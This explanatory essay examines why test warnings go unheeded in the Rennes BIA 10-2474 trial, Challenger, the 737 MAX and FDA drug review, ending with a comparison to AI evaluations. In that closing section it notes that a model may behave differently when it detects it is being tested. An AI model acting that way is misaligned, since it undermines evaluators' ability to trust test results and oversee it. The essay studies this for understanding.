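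According to ANSM's *Chronology of the evaluation and performance of the clinical trial* (2016), eight groups took single doses that rose to 100 mg between July and October 2015. From October, other groups took a dose every day for ten days. The first four of these groups took 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 mg without any serious adverse event. The fifth began taking 50 mg on 6 January 2016, and a sixth was due to take 100 mg.

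By then the volunteers' own results should have raised doubts about doses as high as 100 mg. From the animal data, researchers could have predicted that 10 to 40 mg would block FAAH completely in people. In the volunteers, 0.25 mg blocked about half of FAAH activity and 5 mg blocked nearly all of it. The committee described the drug as about ten times more potent in people than in animals, although 5 mg is one-half to one-eighth of the predicted dose. It did not publish how it calculated that prediction. In monkeys, 0.3 mg/kg had the maximum effect, which is equivalent to about 6 mg for a 60 kg adult using the FDA's conversion factors. By that conversion, the monkey data were a fairly good guide to the volunteers' response, and 100 mg looked excessive from the start.

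Once a drug has blocked all of its target, a larger dose cannot increase the intended effect, but it leaves more of the drug free to act on other targets. This was a particular concern with BIA 10-2474 because it was not very selective. It began to block other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration that blocked its target, FAAH, while the ratio for a similar drug from Pfizer was about 14,000. FAAH belongs to a family of around 300 enzymes, and Bial had tested its drug against only three of the others.

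The committee thought the drug had most likely caused the injuries by accumulating in the brain and attaching to something other than FAAH. Later trials support the view that blocking FAAH is not dangerous in itself. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* (Couttas, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial in which 112 people took the Pfizer drug daily. About 77% of them reported adverse events, compared with 81% on placebo.

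There were also signs that the body cleared BIA 10-2474 less effectively at high doses. In the single-dose groups, exposure rose faster than the dose, probably because the processes that eliminate the drug became saturated between 40 and 100 mg. People who took 100 mg once eliminated half of it in about ten hours on average. At that rate, 19% of a dose would remain after a day, and levels would have almost stopped rising by the third daily dose. But in the group that took 50 mg daily, levels were still rising slightly at the fifth and sixth doses.

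Nobody could have known that last result before giving the 50 mg doses. But the 20 mg group had shown the same pattern more weakly, and Bial and Biotrial did not wait for its blood results before raising the dose, relying instead on those from the 10 mg group. They then multiplied the dose by 2.5, after only doubling it at each earlier step. The committee thought common sense called for smaller steps towards the end, and that the faster increase had probably contributed significantly to the accident.

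The volunteers' symptoms were a weaker sign. Two people in the 10 mg group each had blurred vision twice. According to the expert committee, these episodes lasted 10 to 30 minutes, while the internal report that Le Figaro obtained gives one to two and a half hours and mentions double vision. The trial's monitoring committee dismissed the episodes, partly because nobody on higher doses had reported them. That was a reasonable argument, but Biotrial had no good way to check it because its protocol included no cognitive tests or neuropsychological interviews. The expert committee was "astonished" by this omission in a trial of a drug that acts on the brain.

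### Whether Bial should have stopped

At a meeting in December 2016, Bial's head of drug safety said the company had based its decisions to raise the dose on safety and on levels of the drug in the blood, not on how strongly the drug was blocking FAAH. David Webb, president of the British Pharmacological Society, called this negligent and said Bial had been "flying blind". A company spokesperson replied that every official report had considered the accident unpredictable. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* partly supports Bial by describing a possible threshold effect that no one had expected from the data available at the time.

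Bial's defence holds for the animal results and the type of injury, but not for the choice of dose. In *Enquête sur des incidents graves*, d'Autume and Duhamel (2016), two inspectors from the French social affairs ministry, accepted that ANSM had been right to authorise the trial but found that Bial had not been cautious enough in choosing 50 mg. Companies have reasons to test more than the effective dose, since some patients will clear a drug slowly or take too much. But 50 mg a day was ten times the 5 mg dose that had blocked nearly all of the enzyme, which volunteers had taken more than four months earlier. Even without foreseeing brain damage, Bial could have seen that testing such a high dose had little scientific value.

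Other critics asked why anyone had tested the drug in people at all. In a test on mice, the highest dose of BIA 10-2474 reduced signs of pain by 41%, compared with 76% for gabapentin, an existing drug. The brochure that Bial gave to ANSM and the ethics committee charted this experiment without the gabapentin result. The bioethicists Jonathan Kimmelman and Carole Federico argued that ethics committees should weigh a drug's promise as well as its safety before the first human trial. This would spare volunteers some pointless risks, but early evidence of promise is often poor, and a strict rule would also block some drugs that work.

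### The sixth dose

On the evening of 10 January, after his fifth dose of 50 mg, one volunteer went to hospital with headaches and blurred vision. At eight the next morning, Biotrial gave the other seven members of his group, five on the drug and two on placebo, their sixth dose. Nobody from the company had asked the hospital how the sick volunteer was, although he had been there more than ten hours and had deteriorated overnight.

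CenterWatch's *Trial volunteer death throws spotlight on disclosure* quotes Biotrial's defence that it knew only of "light symptoms" when it gave the dose. The company learned at nine that the hospitalised volunteer was having a brain scan and at ten that he had suffered a stroke, and it then stopped the dosing. The official accounts disagree about whether Biotrial suspected the drug. ANSM's committee wrote that the company had apparently not thought the drug could be responsible. D'Autume and Duhamel found that it had recognised a possible link when the volunteer went into hospital, and that by failing to enquire it had breached its duty to protect the others. They also faulted Biotrial for not asking the other volunteers whether they still wanted to take part, and both companies for not telling ANSM until 14 January.

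The criticism of Biotrial for giving the other five volunteers a sixth dose rests mostly on what was known at the time. A healthy man had fallen ill on the highest repeated dose of the drug anyone had ever taken, and Biotrial could have learned more about his condition by telephone. The protocol called for a halt only if half the group had severe reactions. Nobody knows whether skipping the sixth dose would have spared the others, who had already taken 250 mg each. Four of the five developed symptoms, and at the end of 2016 Bial said that the injured volunteers still had memory loss, headaches and tremors.

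In June 2016 the Paris prosecutor opened a criminal investigation into whether anyone's fault had contributed to the injuries in the Rennes trial or whether they were a scientific accident (Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Essai de Rennes ouverture d'une information judiciaire pour homicide involontaire*). He also said that the man who died had a hidden disease of the blood vessels inside his skull, which might explain his death (Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Essais cliniques de Rennes le patient décédé avait une pathologie endocrânienne occulte*). The disease could explain why he fared worse than the others, but not why they also fell ill.

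European regulators revised their guideline on first human trials because of the accident, and the new version took effect in February 2018 (*The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*).

### The Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Each joint had two rubber O-rings to seal it, a primary and a backup.

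Engineers had seen trouble with the joints in the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters for years before the Challenger accident. In 1977, a pressure test showed that a joint opened slightly under load when it should have closed, and engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected to the design. In 1981, after the second shuttle flight, the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, found that hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring. The designers had not expected erosion. Engineers at Thiokol and NASA studied the damage and found in tests that an O-ring could lose far more material and still seal, so they judged the risk acceptable and the flights continued. The damage returned on later flights. In January 1985, on the coldest launch so far, soot blew past the primary seals in two joints.

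Thiokol then tested how quickly a compressed O-ring springs back. At 100°F it stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. A booster joint has to seal within a fraction of a second of ignition.

The evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers expected the O-rings to be at about 29°F at liftoff. In a teleconference with NASA, they recommended waiting until the temperature reached at least 53°F, the lowest at which the shuttle had flown. NASA's managers challenged their evidence. The two flights on which gas had blown past the seals had taken place at 53°F and 75°F, so the damage did not seem to depend on temperature. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

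The engineers had a stronger case than they presented, because they had left out the flights without damage. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights, and seven had damaged O-rings in these joints. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 19 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be:

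(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (23 × 22 × 21 × 20) = 0.4%

This figure makes the pattern look a little clearer than it was, because the dividing line was chosen after looking at the data. But the spring-back tests supported the pattern and gave a physical reason for it. In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used the pre-accident data to estimate that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F was at least 13%. Their estimate is uncertain because they had to extrapolate more than 20 degrees below the temperature of any earlier flight, but the lack of data at such low temperatures was also a reason not to launch.

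The presidential commission that investigated the accident blamed a flawed decision process, and found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that the managers had broken no rules and had not knowingly gambled with lives. Each time the O-rings showed damage, the engineers reviewed it and found a reason to accept it, and the shuttle flew again. The safe flight that followed became evidence for accepting the next, slightly worse result. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She also argued that the warnings looked much weaker at the time than they do in hindsight, because they arrived months apart, among many other problems and between flights with no damage.

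Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster explains the years before the launch better than the night before it. By that night, the engineers who knew the booster joint best no longer regarded the risk as normal, and they said so. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a joint failure could kill people. Critics can fairly say that a theory about culture places too little blame on the managers who overruled the engineers.

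The idea is also easy to apply after any accident, because engineers routinely accept small departures from a design, and usually they are right to. To tell a dangerous case from a sensible one, an investigator needs to know whether the engineers understood what caused the departure. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, made this point about the O-rings. NASA had claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion went only a third of the way to the depth at which a seal would fail. But nobody could explain why the erosion varied from flight to flight, or predict how deep it would go on the next one.

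The space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 after foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing. Investigators found that NASA had again come to accept a recurring fault. This strengthens Vaughan's case, although this example, too, was chosen because it ended in disaster.

### The 737 MAX simulator result

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, a software system that pushes the plane's nose down. In line with federal guidance, Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would recognise and respond to a mistaken MCAS activation within about four seconds.

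In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. A US House committee published this result in 2020. It found that the result appeared in internal Boeing documents, and that at least four Boeing employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf knew about it. None of them told the FAA. The case therefore partly involves concealment, but the people at Boeing who could have changed the design had the result.

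A safety analysis has to cover slow pilots as well as average ones. Boeing could say in its defence that this was one slow response and that its documents gave the typical reaction time as about four seconds, but that figure only describes how an average pilot performs. The Rennes committee likewise criticised Biotrial's dose calculations for relying on average blood levels and ignoring the extremes.

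The classification of the failure mattered to the design because MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and FAA rules do not allow a single fault to cause a catastrophic failure. If Boeing had accepted that a slow but competent pilot could lose the aircraft, relying on one sensor would have been hard to justify.

Boeing had further reason to revisit the result in 2016, when it extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. It tested pilots' responses to the new version, but according to the National Transportation Safety Board it did not simulate the sensor failure itself, which also sets off several other alarms. The crews in both crashes faced those alarms, but Boeing could have run the test without knowing about the crashes.

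### Telling a warning from noise

Four questions help separate a warning that someone should have acted on from one that only looks obvious in hindsight. Did it concern a specific part of the product or a specific kind of harm? Had it occurred more than once? Was it still unexplained? Could someone have followed it up with little effort or expense?

| | Specific | Repeated | Unexplained | Cheap to follow up |
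|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain lesions in rodents (BIA 10-2474) | Partly | Three animals | No, a familiar finding at high doses | Yes, by re-examining the tissue |
| Lung damage in dogs (BIA 10-2474) | Yes | Many dogs, but no other species | Yes | No, it needed another study |
| Enzyme fully blocked at 5 mg (BIA 10-2474) | Yes | Consistent with the results at lower doses | Partly | Yes, by lowering the top dose |
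| First volunteer in hospital (BIA 10-2474) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, by telephoning the hospital |
| O-ring damage (Challenger) | Yes | Seven flights | Partly | Yes, by waiting for warmer weather |
| Slow response to MCAS (737 MAX) | Yes | One pilot | Partly | Yes, by testing more pilots |

A warning can count without a yes to all four questions. The first volunteer's illness had no precedent, but waiting for a second case would have defeated the purpose of monitoring him. An explanation for a bad result should count only if someone has tested it. Arconic dismissed its cassette result as a rogue one without repeating the test, and Bial had no better support for its theory that the dogs had inhaled the drug.

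The cost of following up matters most, because a finding can be too weak to justify cancelling a product and still justify a check. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, d the chance that a check would reveal it in time, L the harm it would prevent and C the cost of the check, including any delay. The check is worthwhile when:

p × d × L > C

Suppose there was only a 1% chance that 50 mg would seriously injure the Rennes volunteers, and a 50% chance that the blood results from the 20 mg group would have revealed the danger. If we value the harm at €20 million, it would have been worth spending up to €100,000 to wait for those results.

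These questions come from studying accidents, so they are partly shaped by hindsight too. Nobody has counted how many harmless drugs, rockets and aircraft produced warnings that would have scored just as highly. Companies could start to find out by recording, before each release, which odd findings they accepted and why, and later checking how many led to harm.

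## Why institutions fail to act on test results

Investigators often find, as they did after the Challenger and 737 MAX disasters, that the people responsible were short of time or depended on someone with an interest in the outcome. But similar pressures preceded many successful launches and safe aircraft, so one disaster cannot show how much these pressures contributed. To measure that, researchers have to compare many decisions made with and without a given pressure.

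### Review deadlines

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay the FDA to review their applications, and the agency promises to decide on 90% of them by a deadline. From 1997 the deadline was ten months for most new drugs and six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments. Missed targets are immediately visible and could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees, while the harm from a hasty approval may take years to appear.

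*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined 1,034 drugs approved since 1950 and found that deadlines clearly changed when the FDA acted. After 1992, the agency was about eight times as likely to approve a priority drug in its sixth month of review as in its fourth, and approvals fell sharply once the deadline had passed. There was no such peak before 1992.

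It is harder to show that the rush made drugs more dangerous. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a new boxed warning, the most prominent type on a label, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA said it could not reproduce the figures. One of its officials, Douglas Throckmorton, objected that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. The two sides probably defined the deadline differently, because a company that resubmits a rejected application gets a new deadline and the study counted only the original one.

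Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five boxed warnings, but said the FDA's records had missed some too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of the 88 drugs approved soon before deadlines and 5% of the 226 others. This threefold difference rests on only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If the team had put four of those 13 in the wrong group, the true rates would be 11% and 7%.

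The 2012 study covered more years and adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status and the company's experience. It found an odds ratio of 3.27 for new boxed warnings and 6.92 for safety withdrawals. An odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities, so if 10% of other drugs received a new boxed warning, a ratio of 3.27 would mean that about 27% of deadline drugs did. The paper suggests that deadlines cut short the last stage of a review, when staff settle the label and plan how to manage known risks. If so, without a deadline the FDA might have approved the same drugs with better warnings.

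FDA economists disputed this result too. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, said that the data still contained errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. When the economists corrected both, the link was no longer statistically significant. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, by Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), then examined 219 drugs in an internal FDA database and again found no link. The FDA has better records than anyone else, but it also has an interest in the answer. Only 11 of the 219 drugs were withdrawn, too few to rule out a sizeable effect on withdrawals.

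Researchers outside the agency did find a link between approval deadlines and later safety events. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration*, followed 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of safety events (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). But most of the events in the study were boxed warnings or FDA safety communications, and only three were withdrawals.

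Downing and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events, so speed alone doesn't seem to be the danger. Reviewers probably finish the easy applications early and are left with the doubtful ones as the deadline approaches. A deadline could make them settle those doubts too quickly. But doubtful drugs would have more problems than easy ones even without a deadline, and none of these studies can fully separate the two explanations.

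Comparing drugs by the month they were approved avoids part of this problem, because the month itself doesn't affect how dangerous a drug is. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea issued 18.6% of their approvals in December, compared with the roughly 8% expected from an even spread. None of these regulators has a formal year-end target. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects in American and European data. They were no more novel than other drugs, and companies did not seem to time their applications to get a December decision.

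Cohen and his co-authors also estimate how many people this year-end rush kills. They multiply 77 December drugs a year by 1,200 adverse event reports per drug, by the 20% excess, and by the 7.6% of reports that involve a death:

77 × 1,200 × 0.20 × 0.076 ≈ 1,400 deaths a year

This figure deserves much less confidence than the December peak. A report records someone's suspicion that a drug contributed to a death, and the number of reports depends on how many people take the drug and how willing their doctors are to report. The paper also concedes that faster approval might help more patients than it harms.

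Cohen and colleagues suggest capping approvals in any month at twice the average of the previous eleven months, or re-examining December approvals in January. The FDA has instead allowed more time for review. Since 2012, it has counted the review period for drugs with new active ingredients from 60 days after the company applies, and it now meets the company late in the review to discuss unresolved problems. Deadlines still constrain reviews, and for fiscal 2025 the FDA reported that it was meeting its target for 100% of drugs with new active ingredients.

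### Industry fees

The 1992 Act introduced fees and deadlines together, so their effects are hard to separate. Fees could make the FDA more accommodating to drug companies, because it depends on them for money and negotiates the programme's terms with them every five years. But fees also pay for more reviewers, who could make reviews faster and more careful. By 2008 fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent reviewing new drugs.

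The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The evidence that safety suffered is weaker. Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office, found in 2002 that 3.1% of drugs approved in the eight years before the Act had been withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5% in the eight years after it. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (2006), Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, several of whom worked for the FDA, found no significant difference in boxed warnings before and after the Act. Such comparisons are also weak because the drugs themselves changed over the period.

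On the other side, the economist Mary Olson found in 2008 that drugs the FDA reviewed more quickly had more reports of serious reactions. Philipson and colleagues, also in 2008, tried to weigh the Act's harms against its benefits. They estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 years of life were lost, even if the Act was blamed for all the harm from drugs that were later withdrawn. Their conclusion depends on how much the new drugs helped patients, and it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

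None of these studies shows whether reviewers favour the companies that pay for their work. To find out, researchers would need to compare the FDA with a tax-funded regulator with the same staff and deadlines.

Congress responded to the safety concerns with the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which put more fee money into monitoring drugs after approval and let the FDA order further studies and label changes. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* describes a review of 560 drugs that found no significant change in the overall time to the first safety action, although some actions came earlier. Time to action is an awkward measure of success because it would get shorter if the FDA found problems sooner, but also if it approved more dangerous drugs.

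### Who runs the test

A company normally chooses and pays the laboratory that tests its product. A laboratory that reports bad results may lose the customer, and one that skips the work saves money as long as nobody checks.

In the early 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, was one of the largest toxicology laboratories in the United States, testing drugs, pesticides and household chemicals for many manufacturers. In 1976 an FDA scientist, Adrian Gross, became suspicious of its rat study of the painkiller naproxen. Investigators found that staff had invented data and replaced dead animals with new ones without recording it. In one room, which the staff called "the Swamp", a faulty watering system had soaked the cages and drowned animals. Some records had "TBD", for "too badly decomposed". Auditors judged 618 of 867 studies invalid, and in 1983 a jury convicted three former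 managers of fraud.

The FDA published its Good Laboratory Practice rules in December 1978, and the EPA followed in 1983. A laboratory must appoint a director for each study, follow a written protocol and keep its raw data and tissue samples. A quality assurance unit independent of the study staff must check the work. An inspector can use the records to reconstruct what happened to each animal.

Good Laboratory Practice rules make fabrication harder, but they do not ensure that a study can detect the relevant harm. Grünenthal could have followed all of them in its 30-day studies of thalidomide and still missed the birth defects. In 2009 Myers and colleagues complained that regulators had put too much weight on a few industry studies of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, because the studies followed these rules. One of the studies used a strain of rat that responds weakly to oestrogen,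 the hormone that bisphenol A imitates. Regulators had some reason for their preference, since academic studies are often smaller and their raw data harder to inspect.

Fraud also continued in work not covered by the Good Laboratory Practice rules, which apply only to studies without human subjects. Cetero Research, a contract laboratory in Houston, analysed blood samples from human trials, often to show that the body absorbs a generic drug in the same way as the original. After an employee complained in 2009, FDA inspectors compared laboratory records with records of who had been in the building. They found at least 1,900 occasions between 2005 and 2009 when the technicians named as doing the work had not been there.

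In 2011 the FDA told companies that they might have to repeat Cetero's tests. In 2013 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the agency had approved about 100 drugs based partly on those tests, and refused to name them because it considered the information confidential. The FDA said it had found no sign that the drugs were unsafe. That may well be right, since most were copies of drugs already in use, but patients and doctors could not check. More recently, in May 2025, the agency said it would reject all data from two Chinese laboratories that tested medical devices, after finding falsified or otherwise invalid results.

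Frauds like these show what can go wrong, but not how much it matters who pays the tester. The best evidence on that comes from pollution control in Gujarat, India, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor paid from a central fund, and a second team repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than those under the usual system to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show whether the payment, the random assignment or the repeat measurements mattered most.

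Evidence from medicine supports the same conclusion, but less conclusively. Lundh and colleagues (2017) combined research on many trials and found that company-funded studies of drugs and devices were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions than other studies. Some of that gap may arise because companies test promising products or compare them with weak treatments, not because anyone misreports results.

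### Delegation to the manufacturer

The FAA authorises some employees of aircraft makers to check designs on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, but their employer decides their pay and promotion. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all of this work itself.

The evidence that delegation weakens safety comes mostly from the 737 MAX. The FAA at first kept responsibility for most of the aircraft's certification plans, but by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 to Boeing. In an internal Boeing survey that year, 39% of respondents among the employees authorised to act for the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure. The survey suggests a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show how often the pressure changed a decision.

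The FAA has delegated work for decades, and American passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a crash that killed more than one passenger. This record is weak evidence that delegation is safe, because better training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed to it. Stronger evidence would come from comparing designs that FAA staff checked themselves with similar designs whose checks they delegated. This comparison is difficult because there are few new aircraft types and the FAA tends to check the riskiest items itself.

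In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each authorised employee individually, and managers who interfere with their work can face penalties. The agency must also review the maker's assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates a critical design feature. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to an MCAS malfunction within four seconds would have been an obvious candidate for this review.

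An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its certification unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but had not removed them. It is too early to tell whether the reform has made aircraft safer.

### Trade secrets and unpublished trials

When test data are secret, outside scientists cannot find mistakes that the company and regulator have missed. Companies argue for secrecy because the data are expensive to produce and a competitor could use them to get its own product approved. The US Supreme Court accepted part of this argument in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), holding that a company can have a property right in the data it submits on a pesticide. But protecting the investment doesn't always require secrecy, because a government can publish data and still stop competitors from relying on them for several years.

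Selective reporting of trials can mislead doctors about how well drugs work. In 2008 Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the versions in medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and the companies published 37 of them. The companies left 22 of the other 36 unpublished and published 11 in a form that made the result look positive. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA had judged only 51% positive.

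The FDA had all 74 results, though, so this secrecy misled doctors and patients, not the officials deciding on approval. Doctors and patients were also misled about the letters in which the agency declines to approve a drug. Lurie and colleagues (2015), who worked at the FDA, compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. Seven letters mentioned higher death rates among treated patients, but only one of the matching press releases did. The FDA began publishing such letters in September 2025, and sent 19 of them about 18 novel drugs that year.

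When researchers must register a trial and its main outcome before it starts, they can't quietly drop the trial or choose a more flattering outcome afterwards. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) studied 55 large, publicly funded trials on heart disease. Before 2000, when registration became standard for these trials, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Registration probably explains some of this fall, but later trials also had to improve on better existing treatments.

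The 2007 FDA Amendments Act made registration compulsory for most drug and device trials after Phase I, and required many of them to report results within a year of finishing. Enforcement has been weak. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that only 41% of 4,209 trials had reported on time, and 36% had not reported at all.

Publishing results can also cause a false alarm. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski used a register that GlaxoSmithKline had opened after a lawsuit to calculate that the company's diabetes drug rosiglitazone raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. The FDA restricted the drug in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after a re-examination of a large trial found no such increase. Even so, the question was serious enough to need an answer, and outsiders could not have raised it without the register.

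### Dissent inside the agency: Ketek

Senior officials at a regulator sometimes overrule the staff who have studied a product most closely, as they did with Elevidys. The officials may have good reasons, since a specialist can give too much weight to one kind of risk. But they also answer for deadlines and deal with companies and politicians, so they may discount a warning for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

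In 2001 the FDA was worried that Ketek, an antibiotic made by Aventis (later part of Sanofi-Aventis), could damage the liver, and asked for a large safety study. The company recruited more than 1,800 doctors, who enrolled about 24,000 patients within months. Half were to take Ketek. If none of those 12,000 had suffered severe liver injury, the rule of three would have put the upper limit on its rate at 1 in 4,000.

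One of the busiest doctors, Anne Kirkman-Campbell of Alabama, enrolled about 400 patients and was paid $400 for each. Inspectors found that she had invented many of them, and she later went to prison. They also found serious problems at other sites. In January 2003, FDA managers still let the agency's outside advisers consider the study without telling them about these findings, and the advisers voted 11 to 1 for approval.

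The FDA approved Ketek in April 2004. The agency's managers said they had not relied on the study and had looked instead at reports from countries where the drug was already on sale. Those reports were a poor substitute for the study, because doctors report only a fraction of the injuries they see. The managers also said they could not discuss an open investigation with the advisers. That may explain why they kept quiet about the fraud, but they could have taken the study off the agenda.

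In January 2006, doctors in North Carolina described three patients with severe liver injury after taking Ketek. One died and another needed a transplant. David Ross, who had reviewed the drug for the FDA, later wrote that managers had pressed staff to soften their conclusions and that the commissioner had warned staff in June 2006 not to take their criticisms outside the agency. In February 2007, the FDA withdrew approval for two of the drug's three uses.

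Reviewers have reported pressure in cases other than Ketek. In a survey that the health department's inspector general published in 2003, 18% of the FDA reviewers who replied said they had felt pressured to approve a drug despite reservations. But neither Ketek nor the survey shows how often dissenting reviewers turn out to be right. Finding out would require following the drugs that reviewers disputed and comparing them with the drugs they agreed on.

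The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires the FDA to publish its reviews of newly approved drugs, with a summary of any disagreement among its staff and how the agency resolved it. Managers can still overrule a reviewer, but they have to give reasons that outsiders can examine.

### Which explanations have the best evidence

The table ranks the six factors by how well the evidence shows that they distort test results or the decisions based on them.

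| | Best evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The tested company pays the tester | A randomised experiment with pollution auditors | How large the effect is for drugs and other products |
| 2. Secrecy | Direct comparison of FDA files with published trials | Whether it leads regulators to approve worse products |
| 3. Deadlines | Clear peaks in approvals, and higher rates of later safety problems in several studies | How much of the excess harm the deadlines cause |
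| 4. Industry fees | Faster reviews after 1992 | Whether fees make reviewers more lenient |
| 5. Suppressed dissent | Ketek and surveys of staff | How often the dissenters are right |
| 6. Delegation | The 737 MAX and a survey of Boeing employees | Whether delegated checks miss more than the FAA's own |

Researchers have measured the effects of the first four causes, although they have measured how fees affect speed much better than how fees affect safety. The evidence that suppressing dissent and delegating checks contribute to failures comes mainly from individual disasters and employees' accounts of pressure. Both could still matter more than deadlines, which are easier to study because the FDA approves dozens of new drugs a year, giving researchers hundreds of decisions to compare. New airliners are introduced only every few years and rarely crash because of their design.

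## How AI evaluation results differ from drug test results

AI developers usually test their own models, so they face many of the pressures that distort decisions about drugs and aircraft. But even when an AI evaluation is done carefully and honestly, its results are harder to interpret than those of a drug trial. Developers keep changing their models, most evaluations measure something other than harm, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Evaluators have some advantages over drug testers, because they can repeat a test thousands of times and examine what happens inside the model.

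### A fixed molecule and a changing model

Patients who take an approved drug get the same molecule that was tested in the trials. Carpenter and Ezell count this among the conditions that make approval regulation workable, since it lets a regulator combine thousands of patients' experiences into one estimate of risk. An AI model can change after testing. Its developer may update it, someone else may fine-tune it (train it further on new material), and a customer may connect it to software tools that let it do things it couldn't do alone. Any of these changes can alter the risk, and it is unclear when a changed model should count as a new product.

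The company that changes a model may not be the one that tested it. Businesses that build on another developer's model often have less expertise than the developer, and they cannot see the confidential information they would need to test it as thoroughly.

*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, a blog post by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, points out that a drug company that modifies its product must show that the old evidence still applies. The post argues that AI developers should likewise test their models for particular uses and offer them only for those uses. Results would then be easier to interpret, but developers would give up much of what makes a general-purpose model valuable.

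### Ability as a stand-in for harm

A large drug trial can count deaths, heart attacks or recoveries. Most evaluations of dangerous AI abilities measure what a model can do, such as answer difficult questions about viruses, and evaluators infer how much harm someone could do with its help. The score is a surrogate endpoint, like the removal of amyloid in the aducanumab trials. Doctors also know which harms to look for in a new drug, and they have decades of data on harms such as liver damage. Carpenter and Ezell warn that nobody may have imagined some of the harms from AI yet, so nobody can assign them a probability.

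The nearest equivalent to a clinical trial is an experiment by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading AI models of the time. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, working with a type of virus used in gene therapy. They had safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

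The main outcome was completing the three central tasks, which 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) did. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In growing cells, for example, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

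AI models had already outperformed experts on written biology tests, so those scores poorly predicted how much the models would help a beginner in a laboratory. Participants had trouble getting accurate answers for the harder tasks, and beginners may not recognise a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

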